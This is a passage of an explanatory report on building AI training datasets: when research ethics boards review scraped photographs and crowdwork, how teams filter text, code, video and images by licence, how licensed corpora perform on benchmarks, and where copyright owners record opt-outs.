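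A face may make a person in a photograph identifiable, but the picture must also be private. People at a street festival can hardly expect that nobody is taking pictures. The patient whose hand a nurse is bandaging in the clinic's photograph has a better claim to privacy, because people give medical information for a specific purpose. But the picture is on a public website, so the exemption for publicly available information would probably apply. Whichever way the board decides, the team does not have to ask the people pictured. Andrews and colleagues, at Sony AI, explain that many ethically doubtful datasets of people avoid oversight this way.

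If anyone can read the forum, the project is likely to be exempt under paragraph (i), or to have no human subjects if the posts are not private. If a moderator must admit readers, the posts are probably not publicly available, so the team has to rely on paragraph (ii) and record nothing that identifies the writers. Replacing usernames with code numbers may not be enough, because *FAQs from Applicants*, an archived page of guidance for grant applicants, counts any code that links data to identifiable living people as an identifier. A team that needs to follow the same writers over several years may therefore need expedited review, and would ask the board to waive consent. If a researcher joins the forum and asks its members questions, the project involves interaction and is no longer only a reuse of existing posts.

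The volunteers are human subjects because the team meets them and collects information about them. The secondary research exemption cannot apply, since the team is collecting the data for the first time. Another exemption covers brief, harmless tasks if adults agree beforehand to take part and be recorded, but a board may doubt that sitting for a portrait qualifies. Because faces make people identifiable, the researchers would also have to show that disclosing the participants' responses could not harm them, or have the board check the privacy protections. Pratt puts a comparable project, which records people's speech to study how AI produces dialects, under expedited review, and a project collecting photographs would probably be reviewed the same way.

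As a result, the volunteers' project oddly receives the most scrutiny, although they know about it, can ask questions and can refuse. The project that uses scraped photographs may receive none, even though the people in them know nothing about it.

### How universities read "publicly available"

The Common Rule does not define "publicly available", so institutions interpret the term differently. *FAQs from Applicants* explains that the regulation's wording on public sources was meant for data such as the census, which a public body collects and releases for others to use. A snapshot that a stranger uploaded is public in a much weaker sense.

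Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Research Using Publicly Available Data* (2022) defines publicly available data as data that anyone can access without special qualifications, permissions or privileges. Research on identifiable data of this kind may qualify for exemption. The guidance excludes medical records, social media posts marked private, data with access restrictions and data protected by copyright. Taken literally, the copyright exclusion would keep nearly all web photographs out of the exemption, even those under an open licence. Copyright is also a poor test of privacy, since a licensed portrait reveals as much about the person in it as an unlicensed one.

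Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, by contrast, requires board review of all research that uses AI or machine learning, with or without human subjects. The university expects that most of these projects may qualify for exemption. Under this policy, even the books-and-code project would go to the board. The main benefit is that someone other than the researchers decides whether a project involves people. The policy does not make the Common Rule's standards stricter, so the scraped photographs would probably still be exempt.

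### What the US advisory committee found in 2022

The strongest official criticism of these results came from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), an expert group that advised HHS. SACHRP (2022), in *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, observed that AI research often uses data that others collected for a different purpose, such as medical records or social media posts. Boards do not treat the original collection as research and often treat the later use as exempt. The committee did not call this approach wrong, but noted that it predates the spread of big data and AI. It concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people involved.

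The committee then considered the few AI studies that do need review, which use information that is not public, that researchers can readily connect to a person and that no other privacy regime covers. It reasoned that a board would probably class such a study as minimal risk, give it expedited review and waive consent because the researchers could not practicably ask everyone. By this reasoning, closing the exemption for public information would not by itself make researchers obtain consent for web-scraped datasets.

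SACHRP also criticised the idea of "public" information. Ordinary social life now requires people to share things online that they would once have kept private, yet the rule treats this disclosure as a reason not to protect them. The committee recommended a more detailed definition that reflects how technology has changed the line between public and private.

Removing names no longer guarantees anonymity, since researchers can combine datasets to identify people. Machine learning can also infer facts that people never disclosed. SACHRP asked whether such methods let researchers create "virtual subjects" and study them without the rules that would apply to real ones. It urged HHS to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable", as the Common Rule requires at least every four years.

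The committee's last main concern was harm to groups, such as a model that repeats past discrimination in its training data. The Common Rule tells boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from research. SACHRP expected most boards to read this as preventing them from protecting groups against profiling or bias. It also found the rule lopsided because boards may count the benefits of new knowledge to society but not the corresponding risks. Its example of harm to a group was the genetic research that Arizona State University did on samples from the Havasupai Tribe. Tribes can adapt the Common Rule because the law recognises their sovereignty, but most other groups have no comparable power.

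The committee reached this judgement by reasoning and did not measure how many projects were exempt or how many people they harmed. But the judgement is consistent with Pratt's account of the San Diego office, where much of the AI work is sharing existing data and is either exempt or involves no human subjects.

SACHRP could only recommend changes, and HHS ended the committee on 31 March 2025. Pratt was still teaching the 2018 definitions and exemptions in January 2025. Agencies can issue guidance that changes how they interpret "identifiable", so a team applying in December 2026 should ask its board for the current guidance as well as the text of the rule.

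### Company laboratories and European funding

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, and to institutions that have agreed to follow it. A company that uses its own money to scrape photographs and train a model therefore usually doesn't need an ethics board's approval. However, the Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for testing medical products, which can include diagnostic software, on people. Pratt notes that these rules have no equivalent of the Common Rule's exempt categories. State law can also go further. Maryland, for example, applies the federal protections to research on people regardless of who funds it.

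The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, starts from the concept of personal data, which means any information about an identified or identifiable person, whether or not it is public. Applicants must report in an ethics self-assessment whether they will process such data, including data that somebody else collected earlier. Ethics experts screen proposals that raise serious issues before the funder signs the grant, and can add conditions. A team that plans to train on scraped photographs with recognisable faces would therefore have to declare them and explain its safeguards, even if an American board would have exempted the project.

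European researchers do not always need consent. Andrews and colleagues interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, too broadly when they treat every image of a face as biometric data that requires consent. Under the GDPR, a photograph counts as biometric data only if someone processes it by technical means that can identify or verify a person, and there are legal grounds other than consent for using personal data. Horizon Europe's procedure applies only to projects that seek its money, so a company that funds its own research can avoid it, though the GDPR still applies.

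### What conferences check

Conference rules apply to companies as well as universities, because both want to publish. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, researchers whose institutions have no formal review process can use an informal equivalent, such as review by peers or an internal ethics group. But the code does not require review for scraping, because scraping involves no direct interaction with people.

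NeurIPS authors must also complete a checklist, which *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reproduces with its answers. In Question 15, on research with human subjects, authors state whether they described the risks participants faced, disclosed those risks to them, and obtained approval from an institutional review board or an equivalent. They may answer "N/A" if the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects.

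Rawlekar and colleagues tested a method for dividing pictures into parts on several image collections, including CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, and answered N/A to the checklist question on ethics review. That fits the guidelines, since they reused an existing dataset and had no contact with the people in it, and a board applying the Common Rule would probably agree. But a reader cannot tell from "N/A" whether a board or the researchers made that decision. Authors can clarify this with one sentence in the space the checklist provides for explanation.

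Other parts of the checklist apply more directly to scraped data. Authors should give the copyright information and terms of service of any site they scraped. For new datasets, they should discuss whether and how they obtained consent "from people whose asset is used". That wording fits the owner of a photograph better than the person in it, whose consent is covered by a separate entry in the code of ethics.

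Reviewers can flag a paper for possible violations of the code. Ethics reviewers then comment, and the authors can respond. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can, whatever its scientific quality. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) suggested checking how people could have their data removed from a dataset, so reviewers may raise this even where question 15 does not apply.

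For its 2026 datasets track, NeurIPS now requires a dataset's Croissant file to include the dataset's limitations, possible biases and intended uses, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) describe in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. This helps later users but does not replace ethics review. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main computational linguistics conferences, covers ethics board approval in its checklist and asks reviewers to treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation.

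### How often papers reported review

Most research on how often papers mention ethics review covers studies with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, checked whether papers that had collected new data from such workers mentioned review by an ethics board or its equivalent.

| Venue | Years | Papers with crowdworkers | Mentioned ethics review |
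|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (machine learning) | 2018–2022 | 128 | 5% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 2018–2021 | 143 | 10% |
| Springer journals, AI | 2018–2021 | 275 | 11% |
| CHI (human-computer interaction) | 2022 | 66 | 42% |
| Springer journals, psychology | 2021 | 268 | 72% |

Part of the gap arises because nearly all the psychology studies examined people's behaviour, while most of the conference papers had workers rate a model's output. Among studies of behaviour alone, Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that 10 of 22 NeurIPS papers, none of nine ICLR papers and 73% of psychology papers mentioned review. The gap remains, though the conference numbers are small.

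Asking authors directly seems to increase disclosure of some kinds of information. In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist with questions about pay and board approval. The share of papers that disclosed payment rose from 12% to 54% in a year, while the share that mentioned review rose only from 18% to 19%. Authors know what they paid, but may not think they needed a review. In an earlier count cited by Kaushik and colleagues, 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers at leading language-processing venues from 2015 to 2020 described review or exemption.

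These figures are old, and they count only the reviews that papers mentioned, so the true number may have been higher. They also concern people whom researchers hired, so they do not show how often the makers of scraped datasets took their work to an ethics board.

### Crowdworkers and the splitting loophole

Teams that scrape pictures often hire crowdworkers to caption or label them, and must also decide whether those workers are human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues argue that they usually are not. A researcher who labels a thousand photographs is not considered a subject, and giving the same task to a paid worker does not change its nature. The labels come from the worker but are about the photographs. If the team studies how workers' age affects their labels, the data are about the workers, who become subjects. Boards disagree on this: Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier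 College that supports their reading, and guidance from Loyola University that would count almost any published study with interviews or surveys as human-subjects research.

The Common Rule has a loophole, because interacting with someone makes them a human subject only if the same researchers both collect the information and use, study or analyse it. Suppose one team hires workers to write sentences, replaces their names with anonymous codes and releases the dataset without analysing the workers. A second team downloads the dataset and studies the workers' writing habits. The first team has not studied the workers, and the second has neither interacted with them nor obtained identifiable information about them. Perhaps neither team needs review, although a single team that did both steps would.

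A team could deliberately avoid ethics review by collecting data under one plan, anonymising them and analysing the workers under another. Kaushik and colleagues describe a similar case, a 2019 paper by Geva and colleagues that used existing datasets with anonymised worker codes and trained models to predict which worker had written a text. Kaushik and colleagues do not suggest that anyone had split the work to avoid review.

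They propose adding "releases" to the list of activities in the Common Rule, so that a team collecting information through interaction would need approval before publishing data that others could use to study the participants. Since a team could still split its work into separate studies, they also want boards to review connected studies together. That is difficult in machine learning because researchers often think of new questions after collecting the data, so teams would have to keep returning to their boards.

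The amendment would not help people in scraped photographs, because the curators never interact with them. But the work on their data is divided in a similar way, with one group compiling and publishing a dataset and many others training on it. Once the dataset is public, each later user can argue that the information is publicly available and therefore exempt. A review board may never consider the people pictured, however many teams use their images.

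### Should more projects need review?

One argument for keeping review narrow is that each application takes time from researchers and board members, and a delay of several weeks matters to a student with a conference deadline. If most applications end in an exemption, as Marymount expects, the effort may protect few people. Boards may also lack the knowledge to judge a scraping project. The Common Rule requires at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, but none of them has to understand machine learning. A board can invite experts, but they cannot vote. Kaushik and colleagues add that if everyone who supplied information for a study counted as a subject, ordinary members of research teams would too.

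These are good reasons not to send every project to a full board, but weaker reasons to exempt all public data, since a short screening form could separate a corpus of licensed code from a collection of faces. Exemption also rests on the idea that researchers add little harm by using what anyone can already see. That is plausible for somebody reading a forum, but less convincing for a team that gathers millions of photographs, attaches names from the captions and distributes the result.

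Stanford University has tried a wider kind of review outside its institutional review board, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Applicants to one of the university's AI funding programmes had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines read the statement and discussed it with the applicants, who could receive the money only after completing the process. Because the panel was not applying the Common Rule, it could consider the long-range effects and harms to groups that SACHRP said boards would leave out.

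The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. It most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% thought the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey collected opinions from people whose funding depended on taking part, and it had no comparison group, so it is better evidence that researchers will accept such a review than that the review prevents harm. The timing was useful, though, because researchers could still change their plans, whereas conference reviewers see a paper only after the team has collected its data.

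## Filtering text, code and images by licence

Ethics approval does not settle copyright. A team that wants to call its data openly or permissively licensed must also decide which licences to accept, find out which one applies to each item, and discard everything else. Choosing the licences takes little time, although teams disagree about one common licence. Identifying the licences of millions of items is much harder, and software makes many mistakes when doing it.

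### Which licences to accept

Most teams accept works that are in the public domain or under CC0, CC BY or common software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, and reject works under non-commercial (NC) or no-derivatives (ND) licences. They disagree about the share-alike licence CC BY-SA, which requires adapted versions to be shared under the same terms. Wikipedia and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange both use it.

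Kandpal and colleagues accepted CC BY-SA for the Common Pile because it meets the Open Definition. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) rejects it for KL3M, a collection of mostly government text, and counts releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) under an incompatible licence as a breach of contract. The corpus described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), built for a Dutch language model meant for commercial use, also contains no CC BY-SA material.

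The disagreement depends on whether a trained model is an adaptation of its training text. If it is, a company that trains a model on Wikipedia and shares it must use a share-alike licence. Van Oort and colleagues consider the law unsettled and assume that a model could be an adaptation, partly because models sometimes memorise passages. Kumaresan and colleagues argued that their Tamil model is not an adaptation, in which case the share-alike condition affects only people who pass on the text itself.

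The cautious assumption affects CC BY as well as share-alike licences. CC BY requires credit from anyone who shares an adapted version, so a team that excludes Wikipedia for this reason should also credit every CC BY author when it releases its model.

Share-alike text is a small but valuable part of the supply. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) presents a multilingual collection of two trillion tokens, about 4% of which are share-alike. In the Common Pile, the share-alike sources Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, with its sister sites, supplied less than 3% of the raw text but about 22% of the text on which Kandpal and colleagues trained their main model, because the team rated these sources highly enough to use them six times over.

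| Collection | CC BY-SA | Approximate size | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | Accepted | 7.6 terabytes | Code, patents, research papers and wikis, mostly in English |
| Common Corpus | Accepted | 7.4 terabytes | Old books and newspapers, government documents, code and papers in many languages |
| KL3M | Rejected | 3 terabytes | Almost entirely government documents |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | Rejected | 520 billion tokens | Code, old English books, research papers and Dutch government documents |

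Van Oort and colleagues tried to replace Wikipedia with Wikidata, a database of facts under CC0. A script turned each entry, such as "Willem-Alexander, noble title, Prince of Orange", into a Dutch sentence, and an openly licensed language model rephrased the sentences to vary them. This produced 1.3 billion tokens, but the team found the text still read less well than human writing.

A team that cannot decide whether to include share-alike documents can keep them in a separate file, or store the licence with every document, as Common Corpus does. Later users can then remove the share-alike documents without rebuilding the dataset.

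### Finding the licence of papers, books, code and video

Documents are easiest to filter when their host records a licence for each one. For biomedical papers, Kandpal and colleagues used the licence that the journal had given to PubMed Central, a US archive of research articles. They also took papers from a preprint server where authors choose a licence when they upload. That server puts every abstract under CC0, whatever the paper's licence, so the Common Pile has 2.5 million abstracts from it but only 321,336 full papers.

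Books from an index of open-access books had to have an open licence in the index and also contain a recognised licence statement in their opening or closing pages. This second check takes little effort and catches books for which the index is wrong.

Whether an old book can be used depends on its date rather than a licence. Kandpal and colleagues used a library catalogue to find books published in the United States before 1929. Where no established library vouched for a work, Langlais and colleagues applied their own rules based on the author's lifespan and the date of the work. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on Polish text from before 1918, publishes a table with the basis of each document's rights. The project applies the public domain mark only to documents that the holding library says are in the public domain. These made up 93% of the documents from the Internet Archive, but only 84%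 by volume.

Code is harder to filter because a repository often contains files copied from other projects, each with its own licence. Programs such as ScanCode can detect these licences. The Common Pile used the results of such a scan of The Stack v2, a large collection of public code, and kept a repository with several licences only if all of them qualified, so an MIT project that includes one library under a non-commercial licence is excluded. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), whose *MixtureVitae* dataset includes code of this kind, rate it as slightly riskier than text with an explicit licence, since a repository's licence may not apply to every file in it. Van Oort and colleagues accept only four common types of software licence, because the terms of the others are difficult to apply to training.

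On YouTube, anyone who uploads a video can label it CC BY, even if the video is someone else's work. Kandpal and colleagues therefore chose by hand more than 2,000 channels that consistently publish their own openly licensed speech, instead of relying on the label alone. They then transcribed 1.1 million videos from those channels, more than 470,000 hours, with speech recognition software. Checking channels instead of individual videos made the manual work feasible, and they used the same approach for websites.

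### Why software misreads web pages

An automatic filter can miss a page that has an open licence or accept one that does not. Kandpal and colleagues describe several causes:

- Many sites show their Creative Commons licence as an image badge, which a search of the page's text does not find.
- People without legal training write things like "Licensed under MIT-ish terms", or put "All rights reserved" next to "CC-BY".
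- A licence on the page may cover only one photograph, while the article around it remains under ordinary copyright.

They concluded that they had found no reliable way to identify licensed text automatically, and often relied on people to check it. Their method for web pages had five steps:

1. They took 52 snapshots from Common Crawl, about half of those available, from 2013 to 2024.
2. They kept pages in which a search pattern found a mark for CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0.
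3. They ranked the websites by the amount of text and checked the 1,000 largest by hand, to see whether the licence covered all the text or only pictures or some of the pages.
4. They kept the 537 sites that passed.
5. They extracted the main text and removed duplicates and low-quality pages.

The search pattern alone would have admitted 463 unsuitable sites out of 1,000. This figure counts sites rather than pages, and the proportion may differ for smaller sites. It also leaves out pages that the pattern missed, such as those with image badges. Hand checking has limits too, because a site can state one licence for everything while some of its contributors post text they do not own.

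These steps left 51 million documents. Further cleaning before training reduced them to 6.9 million, or 58 gigabytes, about 3% of the cleaned Common Pile. A site that uses one licence throughout is much easier to handle. The recipe site Foodista puts all its content under CC BY, so one decision covered 72,090 documents.

Van Oort and colleagues describe a more careful program that reads the structure of each page as well as its text. It records whether a licence appears in the page's metadata, header, footer or body, and whether several licences conflict. The program gives more weight to a licence in the metadata than to a link in the middle of an article. It found 148 million documents in eight languages, including 2.8 million in Dutch.

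For their own corpus, the researchers wanted no wrongly accepted pages. They kept only sites under CC0, CC BY or a public domain mark, required the licence to appear in the header or footer, and checked by hand every site with more than 250,000 words. Even a licence in the footer may cover only the site's icons. The filtering reduced the 2.8 billion Dutch tokens to 37 million words. Much of that reduction came from excluding share-alike, non-commercial and smaller sites, so it is not an error rate, but it does show how little Dutch web text is usable under strict criteria.

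### Common Pile and Common Corpus trust different sources

Kandpal and colleagues included a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. They therefore excluded OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers, because its licence data is inaccurate, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts, because it depends on a CC BY label that any uploader can choose. They also excluded a dataset of discussions from the technology forum Hacker News, which has no open licence.

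Langlais and colleagues kept OpenAlex and YouTube Commons as sources. OpenAlex lists a licence and a link to the original for each paper, and they credit it with making their 281-billion-token science collection largely possible. They took only papers listed as CC BY, CC BY-SA, CC0 or public domain. They also included two million YouTube transcripts.

They were stricter about web pages than the Common Pile, however. Earlier projects could not tell whether a licence covered the whole page, so they left out openly licensed pages from web archives. They hope to add these pages later by choosing sites carefully and having a language model check the details.

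Both choices are defensible. The Common Pile also relies on a catalogue, taking the licences of 6.3 million papers from Semantic Scholar, a search service for research literature. The two teams differ over which catalogue to trust. Another team can test either catalogue by comparing its licences with those printed in a random sample of a few hundred papers.

Kandpal and colleagues also criticise Common Corpus for not keeping full licence information for every document, but Langlais and colleagues list a licence among the details stored with each document and say coverage extends to the vast majority of the corpus. However, about 10 billion tokens are labelled only "Open license", so users cannot tell from the label what conditions apply.

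These decisions carry over to later datasets. Van Oort and colleagues applied their strictest check, manual review, to web pages, but they took 48 billion English tokens of OpenAlex papers from Common Corpus, as well as YouTube Commons transcripts, which they machine-translated into Dutch. The translated transcripts make up 17% of the Dutch text in their corpus, while the hand-checked web pages make up about 0.1%.

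### How a small project filtered its data

A single researcher can filter more carefully, as Li (2026) shows in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*. The model reads a clinical trial report and judges whether a treatment significantly increased or decreased an outcome, or made no significant difference. The questions and annotations in the training dataset, Evidence Inference 2.0, have an MIT licence, but the 2,657 articles come from PubMed Central and keep their own licences.

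A script read each article's licence statement and accepted only CC BY, CC0 and public-domain articles. If parts of a statement conflicted, the script applied the most restrictive one. It rejected articles whose publishers had added their own terms to a Creative Commons licence. Li could not use PubMed Central's group of articles that allow commercial use as it was, because it includes share-alike and no-derivatives licences.

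Of the 2,657 articles, 1,431 (54%) passed the licence filter. A model trained only on these was 92.9% accurate, compared with 94.1% for one trained on all the articles with the same settings. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Training on fewer articles of any kind would probably also have reduced accuracy, so the licensed articles were not necessarily worse.

Li also reports that information from the excluded articles leaked into the released system. Many articles are too long for the model, so a search formula selects the passages that best match the question. The formula gives more weight to rare words, which Li identified by counting words across all 2,657 articles, including those without a permissive licence. The released system includes these counts. They contain no sentences from any article, so the copyright risk is slight.

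Li began with a model already trained on medical abstracts whose licences nobody had checked individually. That model was built on Qwen3, whose developers have not published its training text. Li therefore claims only that the fine-tuning for this task used permissively licensed articles.

Kumaresan and colleagues found a similar leak in their Tamil project. They did not allow leading commercial models to write the replies used to train their own model, but when they audited the data of an earlier version, they found such text in two places. In one, somebody had used Claude to rewrite 37 lines in a set of questions and answers about the model's identity. The released model did not use that set. A written rule is therefore not enough, and a team should check the final training files as well as the sources.

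### Photographs and their missing captions

Openly licensed photographs come mostly from sites such as Flickr, where each uploader chooses a licence. That choice is much better evidence than the CC BY label that MONET took from the compilers of LAION, because it applies to a particular picture and can usually be traced to an account. However, the uploader may not be the photographer, and the licence doesn't establish that the people in the picture consented. Teams also need to check which Creative Commons licence applies, since some restrict commercial use (NC) or adaptations (ND).

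CommonCanvas, a family of text-to-image models, was trained on about 70 million Creative Commons images. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that reprints the project's conference paper, explains that high-resolution Creative Commons images lacked the captions needed to train these models. A photographer may upload a picture of a harbour with only a date or a file name, and a model cannot learn what a harbour looks like from that text.

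CommonCanvas used an existing model to write captions for its images. In comparisons by human judges, the largest CommonCanvas model performed about as well as Stable Diffusion 2, a widely used model from 2022, though it was trained on less than 3% as many images as the LAION dataset contains. That is good evidence that there are enough openly licensed photographs to train a model of that generation. A team that copies this method should record which model wrote the captions and, if possible, what data that model was trained on, because the licence on the photographs does not cover that data.

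### What licensed text costs in performance

To measure how much filtering lowers performance, researchers need to train identical models on different datasets. Kandpal and colleagues did this with models of 1.7 billion parameters (weights), training each on 28 billion tokens and testing it on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC contains school science questions and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA covers practical tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these four sets and the mean of all seven.

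| Training data | Openly licensed | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Yes | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 34.2 |
| Open License Corpus | Mostly | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | Yes | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 35.7 |
| Common Pile | Yes | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | No | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 |
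| OSCAR | No | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 39.4 |
| FineWeb | No | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 42.4 |

(The paper's own averages are one to two points higher than the mean of the scores it lists, but rank the datasets in the same order.)

The Common Pile did better than the other licensed collections and was about three points behind FineWeb, the best of the unlicensed collections. Most of that gap comes from HellaSwag and PIQA. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text such as personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile largely lacks. People rarely add a licence to personal writing of this kind, whereas governments and scientific journals often publish under open terms.

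The Common Pile's narrow lead on MMLU means little, because guessing among four answers already gives 25%. To decide how much of each source to use, its researchers had trained a small model on each of the larger sources and scored it on these same benchmarks. This is a sensible way to build a good dataset, but it also favours the Common Pile over the other licensed collections in this comparison.

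The Common Pile team then trained two larger models called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. Cleaning had reduced the Common Pile from 7.6 to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. To reach one trillion tokens, the team repeated many of the better sources six times, though it used only a quarter of the patents. For the second model, it ran the same mixture twice, repeating some sources up to 16 times.

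| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Mean of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
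| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and a model was counted as solving a problem if any of its ten attempts worked. As in the smaller experiment, Comma did well on code and exam questions and badly on HellaSwag. Overall, it matched models from 2023 and early 2024 that had the same amount of training on unlicensed text. Kandpal and colleagues write that the first Comma model beat its rivals on over half the tests, but that count leaves out two of the five rivals. With all five included, it came first on five of 11 tests.

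Doubling the amount of training raised the mean by 2.7 points, but the score on the harder ARC questions fell from 52.8 to 45.8. The researchers suspect that so much repetition hurt the second model's performance and expect that a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would do better. Qwen3 scores far higher, but its developers used 18 times as many tokens as the second Comma model, so the gap does not show the effect of licensing alone.

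*MixtureVitae* reports a more optimistic result, from models of 1.7 billion parameters that Nguyen and colleagues trained on 300 billion tokens each. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model trained on their data solved 53%, compared with 6% for one trained on the Comma data and 2% for one trained on DCLM, a filtered web dataset. When they removed the maths, reasoning and instruction exercises in a smaller experiment, the score fell from 47% to 3%. The gain therefore came from these exercises, many of them written by other models, and a developer could add them to unlicensed web text just as easily.

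The best unlicensed datasets still scored highest on average across ten general tests, although their lead had narrowed by the end of training. On HellaSwag and PIQA, *MixtureVitae* did about as well as the Comma data, and both were behind the unlicensed web datasets, which independently confirms the weakness in everyday subjects.

*MixtureVitae* also uses a looser standard, called "permissive-first". It includes government websites that state no open licence, on the grounds that using them would probably be fair use. It also searches web pages for terms such as "CC-BY-SA" and drops those with phrases such as "all rights reserved". The Common Pile's hand check showed how often such a search is wrong. The results therefore show how well low-risk text performs, not how well text performs when all its owners have given permission.

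Common Corpus is strongest in its range of languages. Langlais and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on it that scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B at 79.9%. The model scored 52.6% on choosing a story's ending and 54.1% on matching causes with effects, compared with about 59% for Gemma. Each question in these two tests has two possible answers, so the model did only slightly better than guessing.

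### Where licensed training stands in 2026

In 2026, researchers have used licensed text mainly for small or specialised models. For the GPT-NL model, van Oort and colleagues add about 25 billion tokens from news publishers and other partners, obtained under private agreements, to their 36 billion public Dutch tokens. The private text helps because the public corpus has little recent information about the world. The team will publish only a description of the private text, so outsiders cannot examine it as they can the public text. Their paper covers the data and gives no test results for the model.

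*Wieszcz-XIX* avoids the problem because its language models are meant to be limited to Polish from before 1918, so old, copyright-free text is suitable training data. Licensed data also help researchers who have to publish what they trained on. *Under the Influence* (2026), which studies how to trace a model's behaviour to its training text, uses Common Corpus because licensing makes it hard to share a fixed copy of ordinary web data with other researchers.

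Large-scale training has changed much less. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) finds that most of it still relies on mass-collected data with little regard for licences. In its survey, 31% of AI practitioners but only 4% of the public favoured letting companies train on copyrighted material without consent. The paper also cites Dolma as ethically collected data, although Dolma's licence covers the collection and not the documents in it.

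The main obstacle is still the limited supply of open text. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 18 times as many as Common Corpus contains. The supply is growing, however. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

### What a correct filter leaves open

Even when a dataset's licences are all correct, the owners may not have had AI in mind when they chose them. The CC BY licence permits use "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised", which is broad enough to support training. But much of the Common Pile is older than the public debate about training on people's work. Someone who published a hiking guide under CC BY in 2012 probably expected other hikers to copy it. This matters less for government documents and works whose copyright has expired, because no author chose a licence for them.

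Creative Commons licences are irrevocable for people who keep to their terms, so an owner who regrets choosing one cannot easily undo it. Kandpal and colleagues collected most of their data in late 2024 and warn that some owners may have changed their licences since. Permission for copies made earlier still stands, but the team needs a dated record to prove it.

Crediting sources is harder with a model than with a dataset. Li released a file that names the 1,610 articles used in training and validation, with the licence of each. This list gives general credit but does not show which article influenced a particular answer. Researchers are trying to trace this with influence functions, which estimate how much each training text affected a model's output. *Under the Influence* notes that duplicated text is still a serious problem for such methods, and therefore removes duplicates from its sample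 of Common Corpus, even though the makers of that corpus had found hardly any.

Ordinary data cleaning makes it harder to comply with licences that require a notice. Before training Comma, Kandpal and colleagues deleted repetitive text from several sources, including licence statements, because a model gains nothing from training on the same notice thousands of times. If the model later reproduces a long passage from one of those documents, it will probably omit the required notice. A user could search for the original with a tool like the one Gurioli and colleagues built for code, but only if the developer has published the training data.

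## Checking whether owners have refused permission

Copyright already reserves most pictures and texts on the web to their owners, and these works would fail a licence filter. Refusals still matter because many teams rely on a legal exception instead of a licence. In the European Union, the exception that companies use stops covering a work once its owner has opted out in a suitable form. Owners have to find out about the opt-out and register it themselves, and those who do nothing are treated as having given permission. A team that wants to respect refusals has to look for them in several places.

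### Where owners refuse

| Channel | Who controls it | How to read it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The website's operator | Look for clauses on scraping, AI and commercial use | The wording varies, so a person has to read it |
| robots.txt | The website's operator | Open the file at the site's address followed by /robots.txt | Photographers who post on someone else's site cannot edit it |
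| Notice in the caption or picture | The photographer or uploader | Search for "©", "copyright" and "copr." | It claims ownership without mentioning training |
| Notice inside the image file | The photographer, through a camera or editing program | Read the copyright field of the EXIF data | Many sites delete these data on upload |
| Watermark | The photographer or a picture agency | Look at the picture or run a detector | Detectors make many mistakes |
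| Opt-out registry | Anyone who registers | Look up the picture or its address | Most owners have never heard of it |

EXIF is a standard for storing information inside an image file, such as the focal length of the lens. It includes a field for copyright.

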